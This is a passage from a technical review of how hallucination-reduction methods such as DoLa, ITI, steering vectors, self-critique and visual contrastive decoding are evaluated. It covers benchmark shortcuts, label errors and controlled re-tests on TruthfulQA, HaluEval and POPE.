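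Many researchers later began showing the model all the options at once. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja demonstrated in 2025 that this lets a model find the answer by comparing the options. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options, "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", mean the same thing, so both must be wrong because only one option can be correct. A model can also pick the odd one out, such as the only answer that predicts no harm.

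Turner and Kurzeja combined the two tricks in a decision tree and applied it to 256 questions with the question text hidden. They calculated that the tree could reach 79.6% accuracy if it applied both tricks perfectly, compared with 22.4% for guessing, though they later noted that the 79.6% figure was probably slightly too high. Their working version, which used a Gemini model to compare the options, reached 66.6%.

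Lin and colleagues responded with a two-option form that pairs each question's best true answer with its best false one. They found that models' scores on the old and new forms correlated closely, and concluded that earlier results were probably valid. They still recommended the new form because future models might exploit the shortcuts. Nearly all models scored higher with two options, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign that the extra options had not helped. This is weak evidence, because guessing gets 50% with two options.

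The new form also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it reached 83% accuracy on held-out questions.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cues behind such results. Its classifier uses only six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its words are. The classifier identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy on the 790 two-option questions. (The other 27 of the original 817 have no designated best false answer.) Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Some link between negation and truth is unavoidable, since "no" is often the right reply to a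 question about a misconception.

The team then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern until the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to guessing, which left 476 pairs. The rankings of 14 models on the full and reduced sets correlated at 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. Removing the cues changed the ranking only a little more than removing pairs at random, so the models' relative scores do not seem to depend heavily on the cues.

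HaluEval has a stronger shortcut, because its planted wrong answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its right answers. Turner and Kurzeja found that labeling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination gives 93.3% accuracy on the question-answering part, about 31 points better than ChatGPT's result. A fix that made a model label long answers as hallucinations more often would show a gain on that test even if the model got no better at detecting false answers. The shortcut does not affect studies that use only HaluEval's questions and let the model write its own answers.

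Open-ended answers, TruthfulQA's original format, avoid such shortcuts but need a grader. Chandak and colleagues compared the formats on mathematics problems, where software can check written answers. Multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the software's check of written answers (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect), mostly because models picked right answers that they couldn't produce. Grades from a small language model that compared the written answers with a reference agreed much better with the software's check (0.97). This suggests that a gain in MC1 on TruthfulQA may not carry over to the model's written answers.

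### What the shortcuts mean for published fixes

Turner and Kurzeja's decision tree does not explain the multiple-choice gains of DoLa or ITI, because those tests scored each answer separately, without giving the model options to compare. Surface cues could still matter, since a fix that makes the model more likely to begin an answer with "No" will raise the probability of many true answers. But a cue that the model relies on equally with and without the fix mostly cancels out when the gain is calculated, as does a judge's constant leniency.

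Steering methods are more exposed because they learn from the benchmark's answers. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on nine models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style typical of true ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 26.7% after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. Training on the cleaned benchmark significantly improved five of the nine classifiers. ITI uses similar classifiers to choose its attention heads, so its "truthful" direction may partly encode style. Nobody appears to have tested this by fitting and scoring ITI on the cleaned set.

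Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a related problem in which a steering direction mostly captured the answer letter rather than its meaning. They built the direction from questions about social norms, in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". With those letters, steering raised the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.63 (in units of log-probability). They then reassigned the letters without changing the direction. In one arrangement, the preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.33, while the preference for its old letter still rose by 3.00.

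On another set of moral judgments, however, the effect followed the meaning of the answers. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests of steering can lead to different conclusions. A team that reports a multiple-choice gain from steering can easily check whether the gain depends on the answer letters by reassigning them.

### Splits, samples and exclusions

POPE's random, popular and adversarial splits share the same images and the same "yes" questions, and differ only in their questions about absent objects. A fix that makes the model find more of the objects present will therefore improve recall by the same amount on all three.

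*Do You Keep an Eye on What I Ask?* (2025) shows this pattern. Its decoding method raised recall from about 73% to 82% on every split, and F1 by 7.4, 7.0 and 7.2 points. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also reports a gain that held on the adversarial split. In re-tests covered below, however, contrastive decoding helped on some splits and hurt on others.

The first of these papers probably misprints its accuracy on the hard questions of the adversarial split. The printed figure, 81.90%, is a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 6.3 on the random split. But the precision and recall in the same row imply an accuracy of about 84.9%, a gain of 5.9 points.

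Each team usually samples its own images for CHAIR, as *Watch Closely* (2025) did from the COCO photo collection. A baseline copied from another paper therefore adds noise to the gain.

Small samples have a similar effect on text benchmarks. Sun's learned adapter scored 4.0 points below greedy decoding on the first 100 TruthfulQA questions (95% interval −13.0 to +5.0) and 2.0 points below on all 817 (−4.9 to +1.1). The interval for the first 100 questions is too wide to show whether the adapter helps or harms.

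A large difference in gains between samples may come from a change in the prompt. Self-critique gained 12.0 points on Sun's first 100 questions with one prompt and only 3.1 on all 817 with another. With the second prompt, the gain on the first 200 questions was 4.5 points, so most of the drop seems to come from the wording rather than the sample.

Exclusion rules can also reverse a gain. In another of Sun's runs, the adapter was 0.5 points better than greedy decoding on 200 questions. Excluding the 15 questions that greedy decoding answered with "I have no comment" turned this into a 2.7-point loss, though both intervals include zero. The percentages imply that the adapter was ahead by one question on the full set and behind by five on the remaining 185, so it was ahead by six on the 15 excluded questions.

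That rule is biased against the adapter. A refusal normally fails the combined truthful-and-informative score, so the adapter could only win or tie on the excluded questions. Excluding the questions that the adapter refused would create the opposite bias. A fairer rule would exclude a question if either system refused, and the paper would report how many refusals came from each. The comparison would still be narrower, because it would ignore whether the adapter changes how often the model refuses.

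### Correcting the labels

Some benchmark answers are wrong or debatable. Turner and Kurzeja judged that 19 of their 256 TruthfulQA questions, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports, had no clear answer without a date. Ganesh and colleagues list an answer naming Enrico Fermi as an American Nobel laureate as one of a model's persistent errors, although Fermi, an Italian, later became a US citizen.

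The most thorough correction concerns POPE, which takes its labels from COCO. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images in POPE's most common version. Among questions labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among questions labeled "no". One photograph labeled as containing a motorcycle showed a scooter. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and re-scored 17 models. The table shows five of them, with F1 averaged over the three splits.

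| Model | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | "Yes" answers on the original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 (2nd) | 94.1 (3rd) | 45.5% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8 (11th) | 88.2 (17th) | 58.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) | 43.7% |

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the two orderings is about zero (0.005), but it is 0.28 on the random split and 0.70 on the adversarial split. Only 1.4 points separated first and twelfth place in the original scores, so modest label errors could reorder the models.

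Most of these errors wrongly mark an absent object as present, which rewards models that say "yes" often. If a hallucination fix makes a model more cautious, the original labels will count some of its correct "no" answers as mistakes and understate the gain. They can overstate the gain if the fix makes the model say "yes" more often.

Neuhaus and Hein compared models rather than mitigation methods. *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a faster way for AI agents to examine images, is a rare case in which a method's gain was re-scored with corrected labels on the same answers. Its advantage over a rival method on the adversarial split grew from 1.3 points with the original labels to 1.6 or 1.8 with the corrected ones, depending on the model it was paired with. Label errors that favored neither method would hide about this much of a gain. If the true gain were 1.7 points on the clear questions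 and zero on the ambiguous ones, the error rates that Neuhaus and Hein found would reduce the measured gain to about 1.3.

Correct labels matter more as systems improve, because label errors then make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* answered some questions after a single look at the image, and 234 of those answers were wrong according to the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were real mistakes.

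## Controlled re-tests of fixes for text models

Most experiments described so far changed one choice, such as the judge or the prompt. A few studies have instead re-tested whole fixes on newer models and under stricter conditions. The fixes include DoLa, ITI, learned adapters, chain-of-thought and self-critique.

### How DoLa, ITI and a logit adapter work

A language model normally converts only its last layer's output into token probabilities, but the same conversion works on any layer, and DoLa uses it to get an early prediction. Let *q*(*x*) be the final layer's probability for token *x*, and *e*(*x*) an early layer's probability for it. DoLa gives each token the score

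log [*q*(*x*) / *e*(*x*)] if *q*(*x*) is at least α times the highest *q*, and −∞ otherwise

The condition is the plausibility constraint. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, so each remaining token's new probability is proportional to *q*(*x*)/*e*(*x*).

Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.45 and "Olympia" 0.40, while the early layer gives them 0.40 and 0.10. The ratios are 1.1 and 4, so "Olympia" is chosen. A stray token that rose from 0.001 to 0.01 would have a ratio of 10 and be chosen instead. With α = 0.1, however, the constraint removes that token because 0.01 is below the cut-off of 0.045.

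At every step, DoLa uses the early layer that disagrees most with the final one, chosen from a range the researcher sets. Chuang and colleagues chose the range by cross-validation, tuning on one part of the data and scoring on the other. For LLaMA-7B, the upper half of the layers worked best on TruthfulQA, while the lower half worked best on FACTOR, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the factual completion of a passage than to false ones.

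Li and colleagues chose ITI's attention heads with linear classifiers, the best of which was right 83.3% of the time on held-out answers. For each of the best heads, they computed a direction θ that points from the average activity on false answers to the average on true ones. While the model writes, ITI replaces each selected head's output *a* with

*a* + λσθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activity along that direction and λ is the strength. After a search, the team settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15. The added term is the same for every token, so it costs almost nothing to compute.

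A logit adapter adds a learned correction to the token scores (logits) before the softmax. The adapter that Sun studied most closely, TRACE-LD, also has a gate that controls how much of the correction to apply.

### The gains on early models

DoLa raised the truthful-and-informative score by 12 to 17 points on four sizes of LLaMA. The smallest gain, from 32.4 to 44.6, was on the 13-billion-parameter model. (Sun attributes the 12 points to LLaMA-7B, which gained 13.9.)

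ITI's best-known result is on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, where the truthful-and-informative score rose 32.6 points, from 32.5 to 65.1. Multiple-choice accuracy rose only 4.1 points, from 27.8% to 31.9%. On Vicuna, another instruction-trained version, the truthful-and-informative score rose from 51.5 to 74.0.

There is some evidence that ITI's effect was not specific to TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues applied the directions learned there to three other multiple-choice tests without retuning them. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

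### Sun's six controls

Sun asked whether such gains persist on newer instruction-trained models, which start from higher scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 61% on TruthfulQA with greedy decoding, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76%. The study, accepted at the ICANN 2026 conference, covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three benchmarks (TruthfulQA, HaluEval's questions and TriviaQA). The table shows how each of the six controls affected the result for TRACE-LD.

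| Control | What Sun did | Result for the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Trained on 512 HaluEval examples instead of TruthfulQA questions | Gain fell from +7.5 to +1.0 |
| Several judges | Used Llama-3.3-70B with two prompts, and Qwen-235B | +1, −3 and −21 |
| Simple baselines | Varied the temperature and the top-p cut-off | A temperature of 0.3 gained 2.0, more than the adapter's 1.0 |
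| Length and refusals | Compared answers of similar length, then left out refusals | +0.5 and −2.2 |
| Confidence intervals | Resampled the questions 10,000 times | −4.9 to +1.1 on all 817 questions |
| Random seeds | Ran the evaluation three times | Scores varied by about 1.3 points |

Sun then compared the methods on 100 TruthfulQA questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For DoLa and ITI, the table shows the best of several settings.

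| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 | – |
| Temperature 0.3 | – | – | 61 | +2 |
| DoLa | 65 | 67 | 58 | −1 |
| Contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 57 | −2 |
| ITI | 68 | 65 | 56 | −3 |
| TRACE-LD | 68 | 72 | 60 | +1 |
| HiddenSteer (adapter) | 58 | 60 | 53 | −6 |
| LoRA (adapter) | 59 | 57 | 49 | −10 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 | +12 |

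(Sun prints ITI's change as −2.0, but the scores differ by 3.)

Only three of these methods appear in the comparison with greedy decoding on all 817 questions. A temperature of 0.3 gained 1.0 point (95% interval −1.6 to +3.5), TRACE-LD lost 2.0, and self-critique gained 3.1 (+0.5 to +5.6). The different prompt, rather than the larger sample, probably explains most of the drop in self-critique's gain.

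Sun also found that the adapter changed 15.3% of 2,946 token choices, and that 53% of the changed tokens were function words such as "the" and "of". The gate averaged 0.997, so the adapter applied nearly its full correction everywhere instead of concentrating on facts. Retraining it in 43 configurations moved the score by no more than 4 points, which makes poor tuning an unlikely explanation for its failure.

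The judges disagreed widely. With its default prompt, Llama-3.3-70B gave greedy decoding 59% and the adapter 60%. With a detailed rubric, the same judge gave them 83% and 80%, while Qwen-235B gave them 70% and 49%. Sun reports that the judge's prompt shifts scores by 7 points, but Llama's score for greedy decoding rose by 24. The adapter's 21-point loss under Qwen is far too large to be chance on 100 questions, so Qwen must penalize something in the adapter's answers that Llama accepts. Nobody graded those answers by hand, so it is unclear which judge is right.

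### How far the study's conclusions hold

The result for TRACE-LD on all 817 questions is the most reliable, although it comes from one model and apparently one judge setup. Its interval excludes any gain above 1.1 points. According to the abstract, no token-level method improved significantly on the full benchmark, but DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding appear only in the 100-question comparison. The standard error there is about 4 points, so DoLa's true effect could be anywhere between −9 and +7 points. That range excludes its original gain of 12 to 17 points, but not a smaller gain that would still be useful.

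DoLa and ITI may also not have had a fair test. Sun reimplemented both because the official code does not support Llama 3. DoLa was not originally shown to work on any of the five models Sun used, so Sun could not check that the reimplementation reproduces the original gain. For ITI, Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while Li and colleagues used 15 in one experiment and 20 in another. If both implementations use the same scale, Sun never tested ITI at a strength that produced its published gains.

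The choice of contrast strength may have put contrastive decoding at a disadvantage too. The comparison table shows the method only at a strength of 0.5, where it scored 57%. In a separate sweep, its score fell from 66% at 0.1 to 40% at 2.0. If greedy decoding also scored about 60% in that sweep, the weakest contrast gained about 6 points, which would contradict Sun's statement that no earlier method beat simply changing the temperature. But the sweep may have used a different judge prompt, in which case its scores are not comparable with the table's.

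The evidence on contaminated training data is inconsistent. Sun reports a gain of 7.5 points for an adapter trained on TruthfulQA data with a 27.2% overlap between training and test questions. In another table, an adapter trained on 220 TruthfulQA questions, also a 27% overlap, lost 1.5 points, and Sun does not explain the difference. Sun concludes from the second table that more overlap does more harm, but the scores in that table range only from 59.5% to 62.5%. If the sample was 200 questions, as the 61.0% baseline suggests, the highest and lowest scores differ by six answers.

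The study's headline change, from a gain of 7.5 points to a loss of 2.0, therefore reflects more than one difference between the tests. The training data differed, and so did the sample, since no single run on 100 questions can produce a gain of 7.5 points. The comparison shows how far a reported gain can move, but not how much of the change came from contamination.

Sun compared three methods with greedy decoding on the full benchmark, and only self-critique showed a significant gain (*p* = 0.021). A Bonferroni correction multiplies this *p*-value by three, to 0.063, which is above the 0.05 threshold. The gain was also only 2.1 points larger than that of a trivial control, setting the temperature to 0.3. Sun did not test that difference, so the gain is not clearly larger than the control's.

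### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form and the news part of FACTOR. For each model they tried four ranges of layers, then six values of α, and reported the best setting. They chose that setting on the same questions used for the reported scores, so the results should, if anything, overstate DoLa's benefit. The table shows the scores without and with DoLa, in percent.

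| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
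| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

On MC1, DoLa helped two models, made no difference to five and hurt three. Only LLaMA-7B improved substantially on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR, and Chuang and colleagues had developed the method on LLaMA models. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR.

(For Qwen 2 7B, the paper's appendix shows an MC1 gain of 1.8 points rather than a loss. But the baseline scores there are identical, to four decimal places, to those of one of the DoLa settings, which suggests a copying error.)

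A low starting score does not explain which models benefit from DoLa. OLMo began at 25% on MC1, about the same as LLaMA-7B, and gained nothing. Da Silva and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how predictions develop inside each model. DoLa assumes that the right answer gains probability gradually through the later layers, while a plausible wrong answer is already probable early on. In most of the models they examined, right and wrong answers both had low probability until the same late layer, then rose together.

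If the early layer gives all the candidate tokens about the same probability, dividing by *e*(*x*) leaves their ranking unchanged. This fits the many unchanged scores in the table, though the team could not establish why the models differ. They checked OLMo at several points in its training and found the late, simultaneous rise already present after only 100 billion tokens, so a final stage of training on better data was not the cause.

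### A scoring error in DoLa's multiple-choice results

Da Silva and colleagues also found that part of DoLa's original multiple-choice gain came from how answers were scored. A prewritten answer's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise the total. Chuang and colleagues instead summed DoLa's raw scores, log [*q*(*x*)/*e*(*x*)], without applying the softmax that turns them into probabilities. These scores were mostly positive, so longer answers tended to get higher totals.

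For example, suppose a five-token answer averages a raw score of 1.0 per token and a ten-token answer averages 0.7. The longer answer has the higher total, 7 compared with 5. The softmax then subtracts an amount at each token. If that amount is 2.5, the totals become −18 for the longer answer and −7.5 for the shorter one, which now scores higher.

To test the effect of length alone, the team left out DoLa. They shifted the ordinary model's token scores to make them all positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. This control contains no information about facts, but it rewards long answers. The table shows the change in MC2 in points.

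| Model | DoLa without the softmax | DoLa with the softmax | Constant added, no DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +21.2 | +11.5 | +21.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +22.5 | +15.4 | +21.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | +14.5 | 0.0 | +16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +14.7 | 0.0 | +16.2 |

With correct scoring, DoLa produces no gain on Llama 3 or Mistral. A researcher who reused the original scoring would have found a gain of more than 14 points and concluded that DoLa worked well on newer models. On LLaMA-7B, correcting the scoring error removes nearly half of the MC2 gain.

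The remaining gain on LLaMA-7B also depends on the settings. Da Silva and colleagues got it with α = 0, which switches off the plausibility constraint. With the original α = 0.1 and the same range of layers, MC1 was 25.5%, compared with 25.7% without DoLa, and MC2 rose by only 3.6 points. The constraint suits open-ended writing better than this test, because one token below the cut-off can ruin the score of a whole prewritten answer.

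The error does not affect DoLa's reported gains of 12 to 17 points, which came from open-ended answers. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest raw score, which also has the highest probability after the softmax, so leaving out the softmax would not change the text. Da Silva and colleagues did not re-test the open-ended gains because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 models used as judges. As described earlier, part of the gain on LLaMA-33B came from fewer refusals.

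### Steering that pushes the wrong way

ITI relies on the idea that adding a fixed direction to a model's internal state produces a predictable change. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea using a closely related method, Contrastive Activation Addition. Like ITI, this method takes the average difference in activity between two kinds of answer, but it adds that difference to the model's whole state at one layer rather than to selected attention heads.

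The team used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured how far steering moved the model's preference toward the intended answer:

effect = (score of intended answer − score of other answer) with steering − the same difference without steering

The average effect of steering was positive for all seven prompt formats used to build the directions. But for about a third of the questions, steering moved the preference the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 sets.

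A move in the wrong direction changes the model's answer only if it is large enough to reverse the preference, so fewer than a third of the answers may have got worse. The study also covers only one model and does not measure hallucination. It is relevant to ITI because it shows that a positive average can hide many cases in which steering does harm, and that the result can depend heavily on the dataset.

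Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training sets that predict some of this variation. Steering was more reliable on sets where the differences in activity, one for each training question, mostly pointed the same way, and on sets where the activity for the two kinds of answer overlapped less. The first property matters because the average direction is a good summary of the differences only if they mostly agree. A researcher could check both properties before using a steering method against hallucination. In a master's thesis that extends this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a single fixed shift is often too simple for the behavior it is supposed to control.

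Directions learned from different prompt formats performed about equally well, even though they were often quite different. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Success on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the single direction for truthfulness.

Da Silva and colleagues found similar unreliability across many more models. They tested function vectors and task vectors, which aim to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a change to the model's internal state. The tests covered up to 36 models from 14 families and 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of a five-example prompt in only 20% of model-task combinations. An extensive search for better settings raised this to 52%, while task vectors reached 35%. They chose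 the best settings on the same 50 word pairs they used for scoring, so 52% is probably too high.

### Chain-of-thought and self-critique

In Sun's study, prompting methods did better than token-level ones. The table shows gains over greedy decoding, in points.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TRACE-LD | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
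| Llama-3-8B, chain-of-thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TRACE-LD | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain-of-thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

Sun's abstract reports a gain of 5.6 to 19 points from chain-of-thought across benchmarks, but that range covers only Llama. With Qwen included, the change ranges from −0.6 to +29.5 points, so whether chain-of-thought helps depends on both the model and the benchmark.

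The table also appears to mix sample sizes. Sun gives 817 questions for TruthfulQA and 500 for each of the other benchmarks. But Llama's chain-of-thought score on TruthfulQA, 73.0%, matches its score in a separate run on 200 questions. On HaluEval, three of Qwen's scores (38.5%, 68.5% and 69.5%) can't come from a single run of 500 questions, because each question would be worth 0.2 points. Mixed samples can't explain gains of 20 or 30 points, but smaller differences between rows may partly reflect different questions.

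The prompting methods also had an easier test than the adapter. Sun reports no full-benchmark TruthfulQA result for chain-of-thought, and the comparison of judges covers only greedy decoding and TRACE-LD. A judge might favor answers that follow visible reasoning, much as Qwen-235B seems to have been biased against the adapter's answers.

Sun tested whether chain-of-thought prompting improves scores by making answers longer. When instructed to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, the model scored 75.0%, 14 points higher than with greedy decoding. These answers averaged 245 characters, compared with 554 for greedy decoding, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

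The gain from self-critique seems to come from the second attempt, and the criticism itself adds nothing measurable. On 200 questions, critiquing and then revising an answer scored 73.5%, the same as rewriting it with no critique. Greedy decoding scored 61.0%, and answering first and explaining afterward scored slightly lower, at 59.5%. Asking the model only to verify its answer scored 8.0%, because it replied with just yes or no.

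Sun concludes that self-critique helps larger models more, but there would be no upward trend without the largest model. The gains were about 6 points for a 1-billion-parameter model, 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 3 for Llama-3-8B and 13 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Other studies report mixed results for self-correction. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) compared three methods under identical prompts and found only marginal improvement when a model critiqued and revised its own reasoning. The tasks tested multi-step reasoning, so the result may not apply to factual errors.

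*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages for how often their code calls for a software package that does not exist. Self-Refine, a form of self-critique, lowered the rate of invented packages by 8 to 18 points for Llama-8B and was the best method for that model in all four languages. For the other models, it was often among the weaker methods. DoLa had the highest average rate of invented packages among the specialized decoding methods, at 38.0%, compared with 29.7% for ordinary decoding. It did worst on DeepSeek models but was competitive on some others. Greedy decoding was a strong alternative to the more complicated methods.

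### Six prompting methods across many benchmarks

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (Jerge and Evans, 2025) surveys how researchers had evaluated prompting and multi-step methods. It found that they used many different benchmarks and models, which makes published gains hard to compare. A method may appear better than a rival because it was tested on an easier benchmark or with a weaker model.

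They then tested chain-of-thought and five other methods themselves on a range of models and benchmarks:

- Self-consistency samples several answers and takes the most common.
- ReAct alternates reasoning with actions such as a search.
- Tree of Thoughts explores several lines of reasoning and drops the unpromising ones.
- Graph of Thoughts can also merge separate lines of reasoning.
- Multi-agent debate has several copies of a model criticize one another's answers.

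Each of the six methods lowered performance on at least one benchmark, according to the UVA Security Research Group's post *TMLR* (2025), which summarizes the paper. GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and a document-merging task were the only benchmarks on which all six helped on average. On every other benchmark, at least one method made at least one model perform worse.

A loss on at least one benchmark is weak evidence against a method, because chance alone can produce one. Suppose a method has a true gain of one standard error on each of eight benchmarks. It then has an 84% chance of showing a gain on any one benchmark, but only a 0.84⁸, or about 25%, chance of showing a gain on all eight. About 75% of the time it would show at least one loss, even though it helps on every benchmark. The result still shows that a gain on one or two benchmarks is poor evidence of a general improvement.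 All six methods helped on only two tasks, and neither is a hallucination test.

Jerge and Evans also found that methods with substantial gains on weaker models often did nothing for better ones. Sun saw a similar pattern for chain-of-thought, which raised accuracy by 16 points from a baseline of 63% but by only 2 points from a baseline of 90%. The share of errors removed also fell, from 43% to 20%, so the smaller gain is only partly due to the better model having at most 10 points left to gain.

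### Gains that were never real and gains that did not last

A gain can disappear on re-test because a flawed evaluation produced it, or because the fix helps only the original models. Correcting the evaluation removes the gain on the original model in the first case but not in the second. To tell which happened, a researcher has to test the fix on both an old and a new model, using the original and the corrected evaluation on each.

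Da Silva and colleagues re-tested DoLa's multiple-choice scores and found that nearly half of the MC2 gain on LLaMA-7B was a scoring artifact. The rest of that gain held up on LLaMA-7B, as did a gain of 4 to 5 points on FACTOR, but these gains did not extend to most other models. On Llama 3 and Mistral, the entire apparent MC2 gain was an artifact.

The evidence suggests that ITI had a real effect on the early models. It beat a random direction by a wide margin and carried over to three benchmarks not used in its training. Li and colleagues also had people grade LLaMA-7B's answers without knowing which came from ITI. Compared with their grades, the GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness, but the team saw no sign that it favored ITI. But none of these checks covers the 32.6-point gain on Alpaca, and Sun did not run ITI on Alpaca or LLaMA-7B.

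Sun suggests that training models to follow instructions has already achieved most of what token-level fixes could add. This can't be the whole explanation, because ITI's largest gains came on Alpaca and Vicuna, which had already been trained this way, and Vicuna started at 51.5, not far below Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Higher starting scores don't fully explain the loss either. On Alpaca, ITI removed 48% of the failures (32.6 of 67.5 points). If it removed the same share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failures in the 100-question test, it would gain about 20 points, but Sun measured a loss of 3. DoLa removed 19% of failures on LLaMA-7B. The same share in Sun's test would be a gain of about 8 points, but Sun measured a loss of 1. Either these methods work less well on newer models, for reasons beyond a lack of room to improve, or Sun's versions were too weak.

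The learned adapter has no established gain. The 7.5-point improvement came from training on part of the benchmark, and a second run with about the same overlap produced a loss.

### Tests on current models

No one appears to have published a controlled re-test of these fixes on a 2026 frontier model. DoLa and ITI need access to a model's internal layers, which developers of closed models do not normally provide, so outside researchers could test them only on models with downloadable weights. They could test prompting methods on closed models as well.

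Recent papers still use small, older models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) proposes a new decoding method and compares it with DoLa and ITI on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. It reports that the method outperforms nearly all competing methods, with an MC2 score of 58.76% on LLaMA3-8B. But Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa adds nothing on Llama 3 8B. If that is right, beating DoLa on this model is no harder than beating ordinary decoding.

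The closest evidence on more recent systems concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites a 2025 Wharton study in which chain-of-thought prompts gave such models only marginal benefits and made them 20 to 80% slower. It also cites a 2025 study in which a simple prompt cut GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 53% to 23%. A prompt can therefore still help a capable model a great deal if its initial error rate is high, so a re-test on current models would need questions that they often get wrong.

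## Controlled re-tests of contrastive decoding for image-and-text models

Contrastive decoding is the most widely adopted decoding fix for models that read images, according to Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. It was first used in text-only models. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted it to images in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* and called their version visual contrastive decoding (VCD). At each step, VCD runs the model once on the original image and once on a copy obscured by random noise. The noise should make the model rely more on patterns learned from text, so VCD lowers the scores of tokens that the noisy run favors.

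### How VCD and the plausibility constraint work

Let ℓ(*y*) be the score (logit) of token *y* with the original image, and ℓ′(*y*) its score with the noisy one. VCD's new score is

(1 + α)ℓ(*y*) − αℓ′(*y*)

Leng and colleagues set the strength α to 1, which makes the new probability of a token *y* proportional to *p*(*y*)²/*p*′(*y*), where *p* and *p*′ are the model's probabilities with the original and the noisy image. This follows because a logit is a log-probability plus an amount that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels that amount.

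Leng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a black banana. As they add noise to the image, "yellow" and "green" become more probable and "black" becomes less probable. Suppose the model gives "yellow" 0.5 and "black" 0.4 with the clear image, and 0.8 and 0.1 with the noisy one. The new weights are 0.5²/0.8 = 0.31 for "yellow" and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "black", so VCD corrects the answer to "black".

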